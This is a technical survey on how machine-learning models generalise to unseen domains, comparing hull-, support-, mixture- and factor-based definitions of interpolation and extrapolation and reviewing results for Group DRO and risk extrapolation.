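# Interpolation and extrapolation across domains: how models generalise out of distribution

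## What counts as a domain, as interpolation and as extrapolation

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source absent from the training data. Each source, such as a hospital, camera, country or drawing style, is called a *domain*. Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. Two hospitals are different domains if they differ in their scans, their diagnoses, or the relationship between the two. Many papers use "environment" or "group" to mean the same thing.

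What counts as a domain varies across the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) lists the domains in four of its image datasets. In Camelyon17, which holds medical tissue images, each domain is a hospital, with three for training and one for testing. The domains are camera traps in iWildCam (243 and 48), years in the FMoW satellite images (11 and 4), and countries in PovertyMap (14 and 5). A second table in the same paper gives Camelyon17 50 domains, presumably because it divides the data more finely than by hospital. The mathematics allows this, so someone has to decide what the source domains are before any theorem or benchmark applies.

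Suppose there are E training domains, and write $p^e$ for the distribution of domain e. The *risk* of a model f on that domain is its average loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the borders between domains: it pools all the examples and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. A hospital that supplies ten times as many scans therefore gets ten times the weight. Afterwards the model faces a further domain, from which the learner had no examples at all, labelled or unlabelled.

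No method can do well on every conceivable test domain, so researchers first choose a set of test domains to consider. A common aim is then to find the model with the lowest worst-case risk over that set. "Interpolation" and "extrapolation" often refer to such sets, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) note in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that neither word has a single agreed meaning.

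### Kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a new hospital sees older patients, but a given scan indicates the same diagnosis there. Under *label shift*, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes but what inputs with each label look like, p(x|y), does not. For example, a referral hospital sees more tumours, but they look like tumours elsewhere. Under *concept shift*, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer, perhaps because two hospitals grade the same tissue by different rules.

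These categories overlap. Suppose a finding shows up on 80% of the scans of ill patients and 20% of the scans of healthy ones. Where 10% of patients are ill, a patient with the finding has a 0.31 probability of being ill. Where half are ill, the probability is 0.80. The disease looks the same in both places, so this is label shift, but p(y|x) also changes a lot, and a model trained in the first place will give doctors in the second too low a probability. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, sort every shift into a change in p(x), a change in p(y|x), or both. They add that where the label causes the input, as a disease causes what a scan shows, it is more sensible to assume a fixed p(x|y) than a fixed p(y|x).

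A separate distinction concerns whether the test data come from a known source. In *WILDS* all the data come from one pool of domains, and training and test differ in the weights:

$$p^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\, p_d, \qquad p^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}\, p_d.$$

If every test domain also appears in the training data, the problem is *subpopulation shift*, in which known groups occur in new proportions. If none of them do, it is domain generalisation. Some of the datasets combine both problems.

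The border is less settled than the formula implies. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles and colleagues (2021) consider attributes of the data, such as shape or colour, whose values may be common at test time but rare in training ("low-data drift") or missing from it ("unseen data shift"). They treat missing values as a special case of rare ones. Their remaining category is spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates it with a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while at test time colour and shape are independent. *Change is Hard* (2023) even classifies entirely missing attributes as subpopulation shift. For a learner, though, rare and missing groups are very different. A group that makes up a thousandth of the data still supplies some examples, which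 the learner can weight more heavily. If the group's share is zero, there are no examples to reweight, and the model's behaviour on that group depends entirely on the other domains and the model's design.

### Four meanings of "between" and "beyond"

The oldest usage concerns single inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, follow it back to the 1940s, when Kolmogorov and Wiener used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a random process and "interpolation" for filling in values between observations. In their own definition a test input x is a case of interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training inputs, that is, if

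$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and a case of extrapolation otherwise. On a line the hull is everything from the smallest training input to the largest, and in a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Labels play no part in it, and neither do domains. Krueger and colleagues give the same definition in an appendix, with the comment that they could find no earlier one in the machine-learning literature. Inputs with many dimensions rarely fall inside the hull, even when training and test data come from the same source.

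Hull membership also depends on the coordinates, as *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) notes of its own measurements. For example, in an experiment retold in Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return the number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus counted as outside the training set. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the hull. In binary, however, every even number ends in 0, so any weighted average of these strings of digits also ends in 0, and odd numbers are outside the hull.

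François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed an alternative to the hull definition, based on the idea that natural images fill only a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Under his definition, a model interpolates when a test image lies between training images along that surface. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions of deep networks fall outside the hull but come close to interpolation on the surface.

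The *support* of a distribution is the region to which it gives positive probability. Requiring an input to lie in the support is stricter than requiring it to lie in the hull, because the hull also includes any gaps in the support. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines extrapolation as predicting the label of an input outside the support of the training distribution, and calls the task ill-posed without some assumption about how the new input relates to the old ones. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) tested several neural networks whose training data had support only at 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently at values in between. The paper adds that a model with a built-in symmetry has a wider effective support. For example, if a network's output does not depend on where an object sits in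 the picture, moving the object to an unfamiliar position does not take the input outside the effective support.

Researchers observe only a finite set of points from the support, so they need a tolerance to decide what lies outside it. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) sets a distance ε and counts a task as out of support if its description lies further than ε from that of every training task. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) measure *coverage*, or how densely the training data fill the neighbourhood of a test example. They project a model's numerical representation of each material onto a plane, estimate the density of training data at each test point, and call points with a density below 0.001 "representationally" out of distribution. A test set that differs from the training data only in some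 attribute is "statistically" out of distribution. When they removed every material containing magnesium from the training data of one database, 76% of the magnesium materials still fell in well-covered regions, whereas when they did the same with oxygen, 87% of the oxygen materials fell outside them. The projection and the threshold are conventions, and Li and colleagues concede that density is only loosely related to prediction error, but researchers can compute coverage before they know the error.

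That is not true of every usage. *Density functional theory* is a method for calculating the electronic structure of matter. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in that field, applies "interpolation" to systems on which the model turns out to be accurate, so a system can be classified only after the model's accuracy on it is known. This definition makes the claim that "models interpolate well and extrapolate badly" true regardless of how the models perform.

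Much of the theory of domain generalisation leaves single inputs aside and combines whole distributions. Krueger and colleagues offer a picture. If an input can take three values and a label two, a domain amounts to six probabilities, one for each pair, and six numbers are a point in six-dimensional space. The points on the straight line between two domains are their *mixtures*. In general a mixture of the training domains is

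$$p^{\lambda} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e\, p^e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1,$$

and this is the usual formal meaning of interpolating between domains. For extrapolation Krueger and colleagues continue the line past its ends, on the assumption that differences among the training domains may recur in a more extreme form later. The weights still sum to 1, but each may fall to a limit of −α:

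$$\sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e\, p^e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge -\alpha, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1.$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues call these *bounded affine combinations*. When α = 0, they are mixtures. With two domains and α = 0.5, each weight can range from −0.5 to 1.5. For any α, the set is small compared with the distributions that could occur in the world, because it has at most one direction of variation per training domain, however many pixels an image contains. For example, the mixtures of three hospitals form a triangle.

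Risk is an average, so the risk on a mixture of training domains is the average of their risks, weighted as in the mixture. This equation still holds when some weights are negative, but the combined "distribution" may then give negative probability to some inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore treat an affine combination as a reweighting of risks, which need not correspond to a possible domain. They also prove that allowing such combinations makes the learner's task computationally much harder in a version of the problem where new domains keep arriving.

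The remaining approach defines interpolation and extrapolation by the *factors* that produced the data. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats an image as the output of a rendering function g whose inputs are factors such as shape, size and colour. Training and test images share g but have no combination of factor values in common. A model trained on small and large hearts must interpolate to handle medium ones, while a model trained on small and medium hearts must extrapolate to handle large ones. In a third case, "composition", the model trains on small hearts and large squares and is tested on large hearts and small squares, so each value is familiar and only the pairing is new. Training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, then testing on a sketch of a dog, poses the same problem with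 object and style as the factors. Recent papers still use the terms in this way. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) applies "extrapolation" both to an unseen range of one transformation, such as a rotation, and to unseen pairs of transformations, and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) discusses "combinatorial extrapolation" alongside the senses based on hull and support.

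Describing domains by factors makes it intuitive to say that one lies between others, but only if the factor's values have an order. Schott and colleagues did not split their data by shape, because no shape lies between a heart and a square. Similarly, we can place one hospital between two others only after choosing a quantity on which hospitals differ, such as patient age or scanner resolution.

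### Two intervals on a line

The definitions can disagree even with just two one-dimensional domains. Suppose the inputs in domain A are uniform on [0, 1], those in domain B are uniform on [2, 3], and the test input is 1.5.

The test input 1.5 is interpolation by the hull definition, since the hull of the two intervals is [0, 3]. It is extrapolation by the support definition, since neither domain ever produces 1.5. Under the coverage definition, the answer depends on the tolerance. The nearest possible training inputs, 1 and 2, are 0.5 away, so 1.5 is interpolation with a tolerance of 0.6 and extrapolation with a tolerance of 0.1. If the underlying factor is x itself, which is low in A and high in B, then 1.5 is an unseen middle value, like the medium-sized heart. If the factor is instead the distance from 1.5, both domains cover distances from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test input is outside that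 range because its distance is 0.

No mixture of A and B has any density at 1.5, because both A and B have zero density there. Affine weights do not change this. With α = 0.5, the definition allows 1.5A − 0.5B, which has density 1.5 on [0, 1], −0.5 on [2, 3], and zero at 1.5. The total is 1, but no data could come from this combination because a probability density cannot be negative. The corresponding "risk" can also be negative, even when no single loss is. For example, a model with risk 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B gets 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10.

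In an example where the domains overlap, A puts 60% of its probability on [0, 1] and 40% on [2, 3], and B does the reverse. The same weights now give [0, 1] a share of 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and [2, 3] a share of 0.3, which is a valid distribution. Mixtures of A and B cannot reach it, because their shares stay between 40% and 60%, so it lies beyond the training domains by the distributional definition. It is not new by the hull or support definitions, since A and B also produce every input it produces. 3A − 2B puts all the probability on [0, 1], and any larger weight on A makes the probability of [2, 3] negative. Whether an affine combination describes a possible domain thus depends on α and on how much the training domains overlap.

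As with the zero at 1.5, any input that has probability zero in every training domain also has probability zero in every affine combination of them. "Extrapolation" in this sense therefore never reaches a new input, but it can exaggerate differences in frequency between the training domains. Krueger and colleagues mention an image classifier that fails on cows at the beach because it learned to rely on grass. Suppose that 80% of the cow photographs in one training domain and 90% in another show grass, and the rest show a beach. A test domain with only 20% grass is then an affine combination of the two, with the rather extreme weights 7 and −6. If neither training domain included cows on beaches, every affine combination would lack them too.

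Combining data points, unlike combining distributions, creates new inputs. For example, averaging 0.9 from A and 2.1 from B gives 1.5. The training technique mixup averages pairs of examples in this way. *BrokenBind* (2026) also allows weights below 0 or above 1, which produces points beyond either end of the segment between two examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered interpolating between samples but set it aside as unlikely to mean much for complex data such as images. The average of two photographs, for instance, usually looks like a double exposure. They suggest that, given a model of how the data arise, interpolating its parameters would be more natural. This is close to the approach through factors.

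"Interpolation" also has a sense that doesn't depend on where the test data lie. A model is in the *interpolation regime* when its training loss is zero, like a curve that passes through every data point. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with their geometric definition, which is easy to do when a paper uses both senses, as Rosenfeld and colleagues do in one introduction. Freeborn describes experiments in which large networks fitted randomly assigned labels perfectly. Those networks were in the interpolation regime but had learned nothing that could help with a new input, inside or outside the hull. In the two-interval example, a curve can pass through every training point from A and B and take any value at 1.5.

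## Geometric measurements: do test inputs fall inside the hull of the training inputs?

Standard optimisation software can test whether a new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs. It either finds weights that reproduce the input as an average of training inputs or proves that none exist. In two dimensions, a new input usually lies in the hull. When ten points fall at random in a square, the probability that none of them lies in the hull of the other nine is about 0.02%, by a formula that Balestriero and colleagues quote from the mathematician Pavel Valtr. New inputs almost never lie in the hull in a hundred dimensions, and Balestriero and colleagues concluded in 2021 that every model in practical use extrapolates.

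### How many points it takes to fill a ball

Their theoretical evidence is a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about random points spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, when d is large a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if N is above

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d},$$

and almost surely falls outside if N is below. For d = 100 the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 1.1 × 10^13. That is roughly ten million times the size of ImageNet, a collection of photographs with about a million training images.

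The number of points required is actually much higher. The probability that a new point drawn uniformly from the ball lands in the hull equals the share of the ball that the hull fills. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that this share stays near zero until N reaches roughly d^((d+1)/2), which is 10^101 for d = 100. The smaller number, 2^(d/2), is the sample size at which the first few sample points begin to fall inside the hull of the others. A rough calculation shows why the two thresholds differ. The hull of 2^(d/2) points reaches out to about 0.71 of the ball's radius, and a ball of that radius has only 2^(−d/2) of the full volume. About one of the 2^(d/2) sample points should therefore lie inside, but for d = 100 a new point has only a one in 10^15 chance of doing so. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional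 ball lies just under its surface, in the region that the hull's flat faces cut off. The error doesn't weaken the paper's argument, since the correct threshold makes interpolation even rarer.

The number of training points needed for their hull to cover the data depends heavily on the data's shape. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) notes that for a cube, a number exponential in the dimension d is enough. For Gaussian data, Bonnet and colleagues give a threshold of about e^(d/2), or 5 × 10^21 points when d = 100. This formula implies that N points can cover about 2 ln N dimensions, which is 22 for a training set of 50,000 and 28 for a million. Doubling the data adds only 1.4 dimensions.

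### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

Images occupy only part of the space of pixel values, unlike these points, which fill a ball. Photographs of an object on a turntable, for instance, lie on a curve, however many pixels each has, because only the angle varies. The number of variables needed to describe the data is their *intrinsic dimension*, and the question is whether a low intrinsic dimension brings test inputs back inside the hull.

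Balestriero and colleagues checked this on artificial data, estimating each probability from 500,000 simulated trials. With Gaussian data that filled all d dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep a constant share of new points inside the hull grew exponentially with d. It also grew exponentially when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound around the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. But when they confined Gaussian data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number of samples needed. That number therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, which is also the dimension of the hull.

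A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through two dimensions, so the hull of any finite set of points on it is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. No new point on the circle falls inside the hull, however large the sample. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses nearly the same example against a detector that flags every input outside the hull of the training data. The detector works on a line, but if a small share ε of the data is spread over the disc and the rest lies on the circle, the hull of any finite sample contains at most ε of the data, so the detector flags almost everything.

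New points drawn from a circle are in the support of the distribution, but they almost always fall outside the hull of a finite sample. A Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no test point can lie outside it, yet in a hundred dimensions nearly all new points fall outside the hull of any realistic sample. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* mentions the scarcity of test points inside the hull as a motive for methods that predict outside the training support, but that scarcity doesn't show that test points lie outside it.

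### Real images

Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (photographs) fell inside the hull of the training images. They varied the number of dimensions in two ways, by keeping only a patch from the centre of each image or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. The largest versions had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of the dimensions of a full MNIST image, 5% for CIFAR and less than 1% for ImageNet. In all three datasets, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. The share for full images can be no higher than the share for patches, because a weighted average of training images that reproduces a whole test image also reproduces every patch of it.

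Test images might still fall inside the hull more often in a trained network's representation than in raw pixels. ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, converts each image into 512 numbers, called the image's *embedding*. The researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and repeated the count. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained ResNet18 and with random linear combinations of the pixels.

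| Share of test images inside the hull, for 10 / 20 / 30 dimensions | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet | 95% / 52% / 14% | 92% / 21% / 0% | 90% / 26% / 1% |
| Untrained ResNet18 | 94% / 21% / 0% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 91% / 30% / 3% |
| Random combinations of pixels | 83% / 12% / 0% | 89% / 41% / 15% | 81% / 48% / 22% |

The steep drop between 10 and 30 dimensions is about where the Gaussian formula predicts it. The pretrained figures for MNIST are uncertain, with a spread of 17 points at 20 dimensions and 12 at 30, while the other columns are steadier. Training on ImageNet makes the network far better at recognising the objects in these photographs, but it did not bring more ImageNet test images inside the hull. At 30 dimensions, random combinations of pixels had the largest share inside, although they are a poor basis for recognising anything.

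Balestriero and colleagues conclude that deployed models are almost always extrapolating, that extrapolation is therefore not something to avoid in itself, and that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform. They call for geometric definitions that match performance better. Their evidence is a count of how many test images fall inside the hull. They did not compare a model's accuracy on images inside and outside it, which would have been possible at 10 or 20 dimensions. For high-dimensional data, the count is still enough, because if nearly every test image lies outside the hull, including those that models classify correctly, hull membership cannot distinguish the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

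Hull membership also cannot separate old domains from new ones. All these test images came from the same source as the training images. New scans from a hospital in the training data and scans from a hospital the model has never seen would both count as extrapolation, even if the model did well on the first and badly on the second. People who say that models extrapolate badly usually mean cases like the second hospital, and success on familiar sources neither refutes them nor gives reason for confidence in such cases. For data with few dimensions, such as a table with five columns, most ordinary test inputs fall inside the hull, so an input outside it may be a useful warning.

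### Can anyone measure interpolation on a latent manifold?

Chollet's alternative is interpolation along the curved surface of natural images (the *latent manifold*). By this definition, a new point between two neighbours on the circle counts as interpolation even though it lies outside the polygon. In Freeborn's account, a deep network learns to unfold the surface, so that averaging between nearby examples gives good predictions. *Manning's Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook, adds that generalisation depends on dense coverage of the surface by the training data. Chollet's reply therefore implies that a model should perform well where coverage is dense and badly where it is thin. To test this, a researcher would have to locate the surface and measure distance along it without first looking at where the model succeeds.

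The ResNet18 measurements test one version of the reply. If the network had flattened the images into a space of few dimensions, the share of test images inside the hull would have stayed high as more embedding dimensions were included, as it did for the Gaussian data in a four-dimensional subspace. It fell to 1%, so the embedding is not flat and low-dimensional in that sense. Hull counts can't test a weaker version, in which the images lie on a surface that is still curved within the 512 dimensions and each test image has training images near it on that surface.

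Distance along a surface is also harder to define than straight-line distance. Generative models produce images from points in a latent space, and researchers often move in a straight line between two points to show what lies between their images. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures path length with a metric derived from the generative model and finds curves that are shorter than the straight line. The two routes can differ by any amount, so what lies "between" two images depends on the choice of metric.

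Flat plots can't reliably show whether a point lies inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular visualisation methods to project the corners of a many-dimensional cube onto a plane. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but every method lost this information, and the plots gave a false impression of interpolation. Compressing the data in a way that roughly preserves distances does not help either. The guarantee they cite for such compression requires at least 24 ln N dimensions for N points, or about 330 for a million images. By the Gaussian formula, the hull of a million points can be expected to contain new points only up to 28 dimensions.

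In *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al* (2025), the statistician Tengyao Wang remarks that researchers routinely invoke the manifold hypothesis but rarely explain it in probabilistic terms, and welcomes a model that tries to do so. Freeborn likewise offers no measurement to support the verdict that both sides are probably right. The reply is a plausible explanation of why networks succeed on ordinary test data, but these sources don't test it. It would become circular if people defined the surface by whichever inputs the model handles well.

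A more exact way to relate predictions to training examples comes from a 2020 theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, restate it as

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \int_0^T \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Here f_t is the model at time t during training, and g_i(t), the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, measures the model's error on training example i. The output for x after training is the output before training plus one contribution from each training example. The size of each contribution depends on the error on that example and on K_t, the inner product of the model's gradients at x and at that example. Two inputs are thus similar if the same small change to the parameters moves the output for both, and inputs far apart in pixel space can be similar in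 this sense.

In a loose sense, the formula makes every prediction an interpolation among training examples. But it covers bad predictions as well as good ones, and its weights can be negative, so it does not sort inputs into two classes any better than the hull does. The training examples can account for more or less of the new input's gradient. Guo and colleagues report that, in simple examples, gaps in the rank of these gradients reveal where extrapolation fails. Their extension of the theorem to the randomised training used in practice assumes smooth networks, which excludes networks that use the common ReLU activation function, such as ResNet18.

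### Distance instead of membership

Hull membership is a yes-or-no property with the same value for almost every high-dimensional input, whereas distance to the hull can differ between inputs. *Mochi* (2026), a paper on models for graph data, measures distance to a hull for a different purpose. It represents each class by a prototype, a single point in the embedding space, and computes how far each prototype lies from the hull of the others. A prototype inside that hull is a problem if the classifier scores each class by the inner product of the input with its prototype. Such a prototype is a weighted average of the others, so its score can never exceed all of theirs, and its class can at best tie for the highest score. The paper reports several prototypes inside or near the hull of the others in three real datasets.

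Distance to the nearest training example is a simpler measure, but it also behaves oddly in high dimensions. For Gaussian data with a large number of dimensions d and variance 1/d in each coordinate, a typical point lies about 1 from the centre and about 1.41 from any other point, so an ordinary test input has no near neighbour unless the sample is enormous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a moderately sized sample from this distribution remains far from the distribution under standard distances, even though it is large enough to estimate many simple averages accurately. The paper treats this as a warning about those distances and defines another that counts only differences that a limited class of neural networks can detect. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate this distance.

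*Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) proves a bound on a network's test error that depends on the training error at the nearest neighbours and on a distance between the test and training sets, measured after the network's first layer. A short distance guarantees a low test error if the network fits those neighbours well, but a long distance doesn't show whether the error is high or low. The distance also includes the labels, so computing it for a new domain requires labelled data from that domain.

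*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment in which the distant test inputs whose answers could be determined were, on average, farther from the training data than those whose answers could not. The task follows a periodic law, and the training data cover 61% of one period. For 56.3% of the distant inputs, subtracting whole periods gives a point inside the covered part, so the training data and the law together determine the answer. A formula recovered from the training data predicted these answers with an error of about 10^−16. The mean nearest-neighbour distance to the training data was 1.16 for these inputs and 0.82 for the undetermined ones. In a random pair with one input of each kind, the determined one was farther away 69% of the time. A detector that abstained on distant inputs rejected both kinds.

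For an ordinary neural network, though, abstaining would have been correct. An ensemble of six networks failed equally, and with false confidence, on both kinds of input. A method that could represent the periodic law handled the same distant input easily, while one that had not learned the law failed, so no distance computed from the inputs alone could have correctly predicted both results.

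## Theory: worst-case guarantees for a single new domain

Theorists often state the search for the model with the lowest worst-case risk as a game with one round. The learner sees the training domains and picks a model f. An adversary who knows f then picks a test distribution Q from a permitted set $\mathcal{Q}$, and the learner's loss is the model's risk on it. The learner therefore wants the model that solves

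$$\min_f \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f).$$

A guarantee against the adversary is just a guarantee for every distribution in the set $\mathcal{Q}$, so its value depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$.

### Mixtures of the training domains

In *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), the permitted set contains all mixtures of the training domains. This suits cases where the proportions of known groups may change. For example, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they have had, and notes that group sizes may change with clinical practice.

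Allowing mixtures turns out to add nothing to the worst training domain. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the training risks, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;\le\; \sum_e \lambda_e \max_{e'} R_{e'}(f) \;=\; \max_{e'} R_{e'}(f).$$

The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the weight on the worst domain. The mixtures form a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with the training domains at the vertices, and a linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a vertex.

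A model with risks of 0.10 and 0.30 on two hospitals therefore has a risk of at most 0.30 on any mixture of them, so nobody needs to test the mixtures. But this also means that Group DRO requires good performance only on the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this form of interpolation does not constrain the learner further.

The proof uses true risks, but the learner has to estimate them from samples. In the bounds of *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the group with the fewest examples limits the accuracy of the guarantee. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) enlarges the permitted set to let each group's own distribution differ from the one in the data too.

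### Group DRO in large networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical training algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high loss after each step and updates the model using the new weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) shows the vertex result in a similar scheme, where the groups are four versions of a speech-training task. At the training step the paper examines, all the weight was on the hardest version unless a penalty kept the weights spread out.

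Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM on three datasets in which a misleading attribute is correlated with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA has photographs of faces, and MultiNLI has pairs of sentences. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under the usual settings, with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping.

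| Worst-group accuracy, ERM / Group DRO | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | – | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under the usual settings, a large network fits nearly every training example. Its training loss is close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost nothing to improve, and the errors on rare groups appear only at test time. Strong regularisation (the penalty or early stopping) prevents the perfect fit. ERM then fits the small groups poorly, while Group DRO keeps their training accuracy high, and that accuracy generalises to new examples. Without strong regularisation, Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, little on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA, although Sagawa and colleagues report no gain in this setting.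 Under the strong penalty, the table shows Group DRO ahead of ERM by 49 and 63 points, although Rosenfeld and colleagues cite the study as finding it no better than strongly regularised ERM.

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI (64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO). For non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that reproduce the Group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where Group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

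All the test groups in these experiments also occur in the training data. The results therefore support Group DRO when known groups appear in new proportions, which is the case the mixture guarantee covers, but provide little evidence about its performance at a new hospital.

Recent results are more mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested correction methods on image data with few examples and very strong misleading correlations. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of the training images to break the misleading correlation. The comparison may understate Group DRO, because the study applied it to a network that had already learned the wrong rule instead of using it from the start. Delzer and Bender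 also found that researchers cannot reliably choose settings with so few minority examples in the validation data. This is a particular problem for Group DRO, because its gains depend heavily on the strength of regularisation.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Standard Group DRO reduced the group losses by 7% to 9% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy fell on some measures. The paper's modified version reduced the losses further and avoided the largest of these drops.

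### Extrapolating the risks

*Risk extrapolation* (REx), the method that Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, allows the adversary bounded affine combinations, in which each weight may fall to −α. The worst case is again at a vertex. To see why, write each weight as $\lambda_e = -\alpha + \mu_e$. The $\mu_e$ are non-negative and sum to $1 + E\alpha$, so

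$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e \;=\; \sum_e \mu_e R_e - \alpha \sum_e R_e \;\le\; (1+E\alpha)\max_e R_e - \alpha\sum_e R_e.$$

The adversary reaches the limit by giving every domain except the worst a weight of −α and the worst domain whatever weight brings the total to 1. With risks of 0.10 and 0.30 and α = 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. The weights are −0.5 and 1.5, which give the same result, −0.5 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

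For two domains, the formula equals the average risk plus (½ + α) times the gap between the risks. A model can therefore improve its score by doing worse on its best domain. Penalising the gap can still make sense, because a gap between the training domains may be a sign that the model relies on something that varies from one domain to the next.

Coloured MNIST, a standard test case, shows how this can help. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), but the labels are noisy, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Predicting "high" for green and "low" for red is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour therefore has training risks of 0.20 and 0.10, while one that uses only shape has a risk of 0.25 in both domains. ERM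 and Group DRO both select the colour model. The REx objective is 0.20 + 0.10α for colour and 0.25 for shape, so REx selects the shape model once α exceeds 0.5.

Only the link between colour and label changes, so the test domain is an affine combination of the training domains, with weights 8 and −7. The colour model's risk there is 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, while the shape model's stays at 0.25. In the experiment, test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM, 22.3% for Group DRO and 66.1% for REx. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these figures came from tuning on the test set. On a suite of benchmarks where they tuned only on training domains, REx and ERM performed about equally well.

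In practice they preferred a variant called V-REx, which they found simpler and more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_E) + \sum_e R_e.$$

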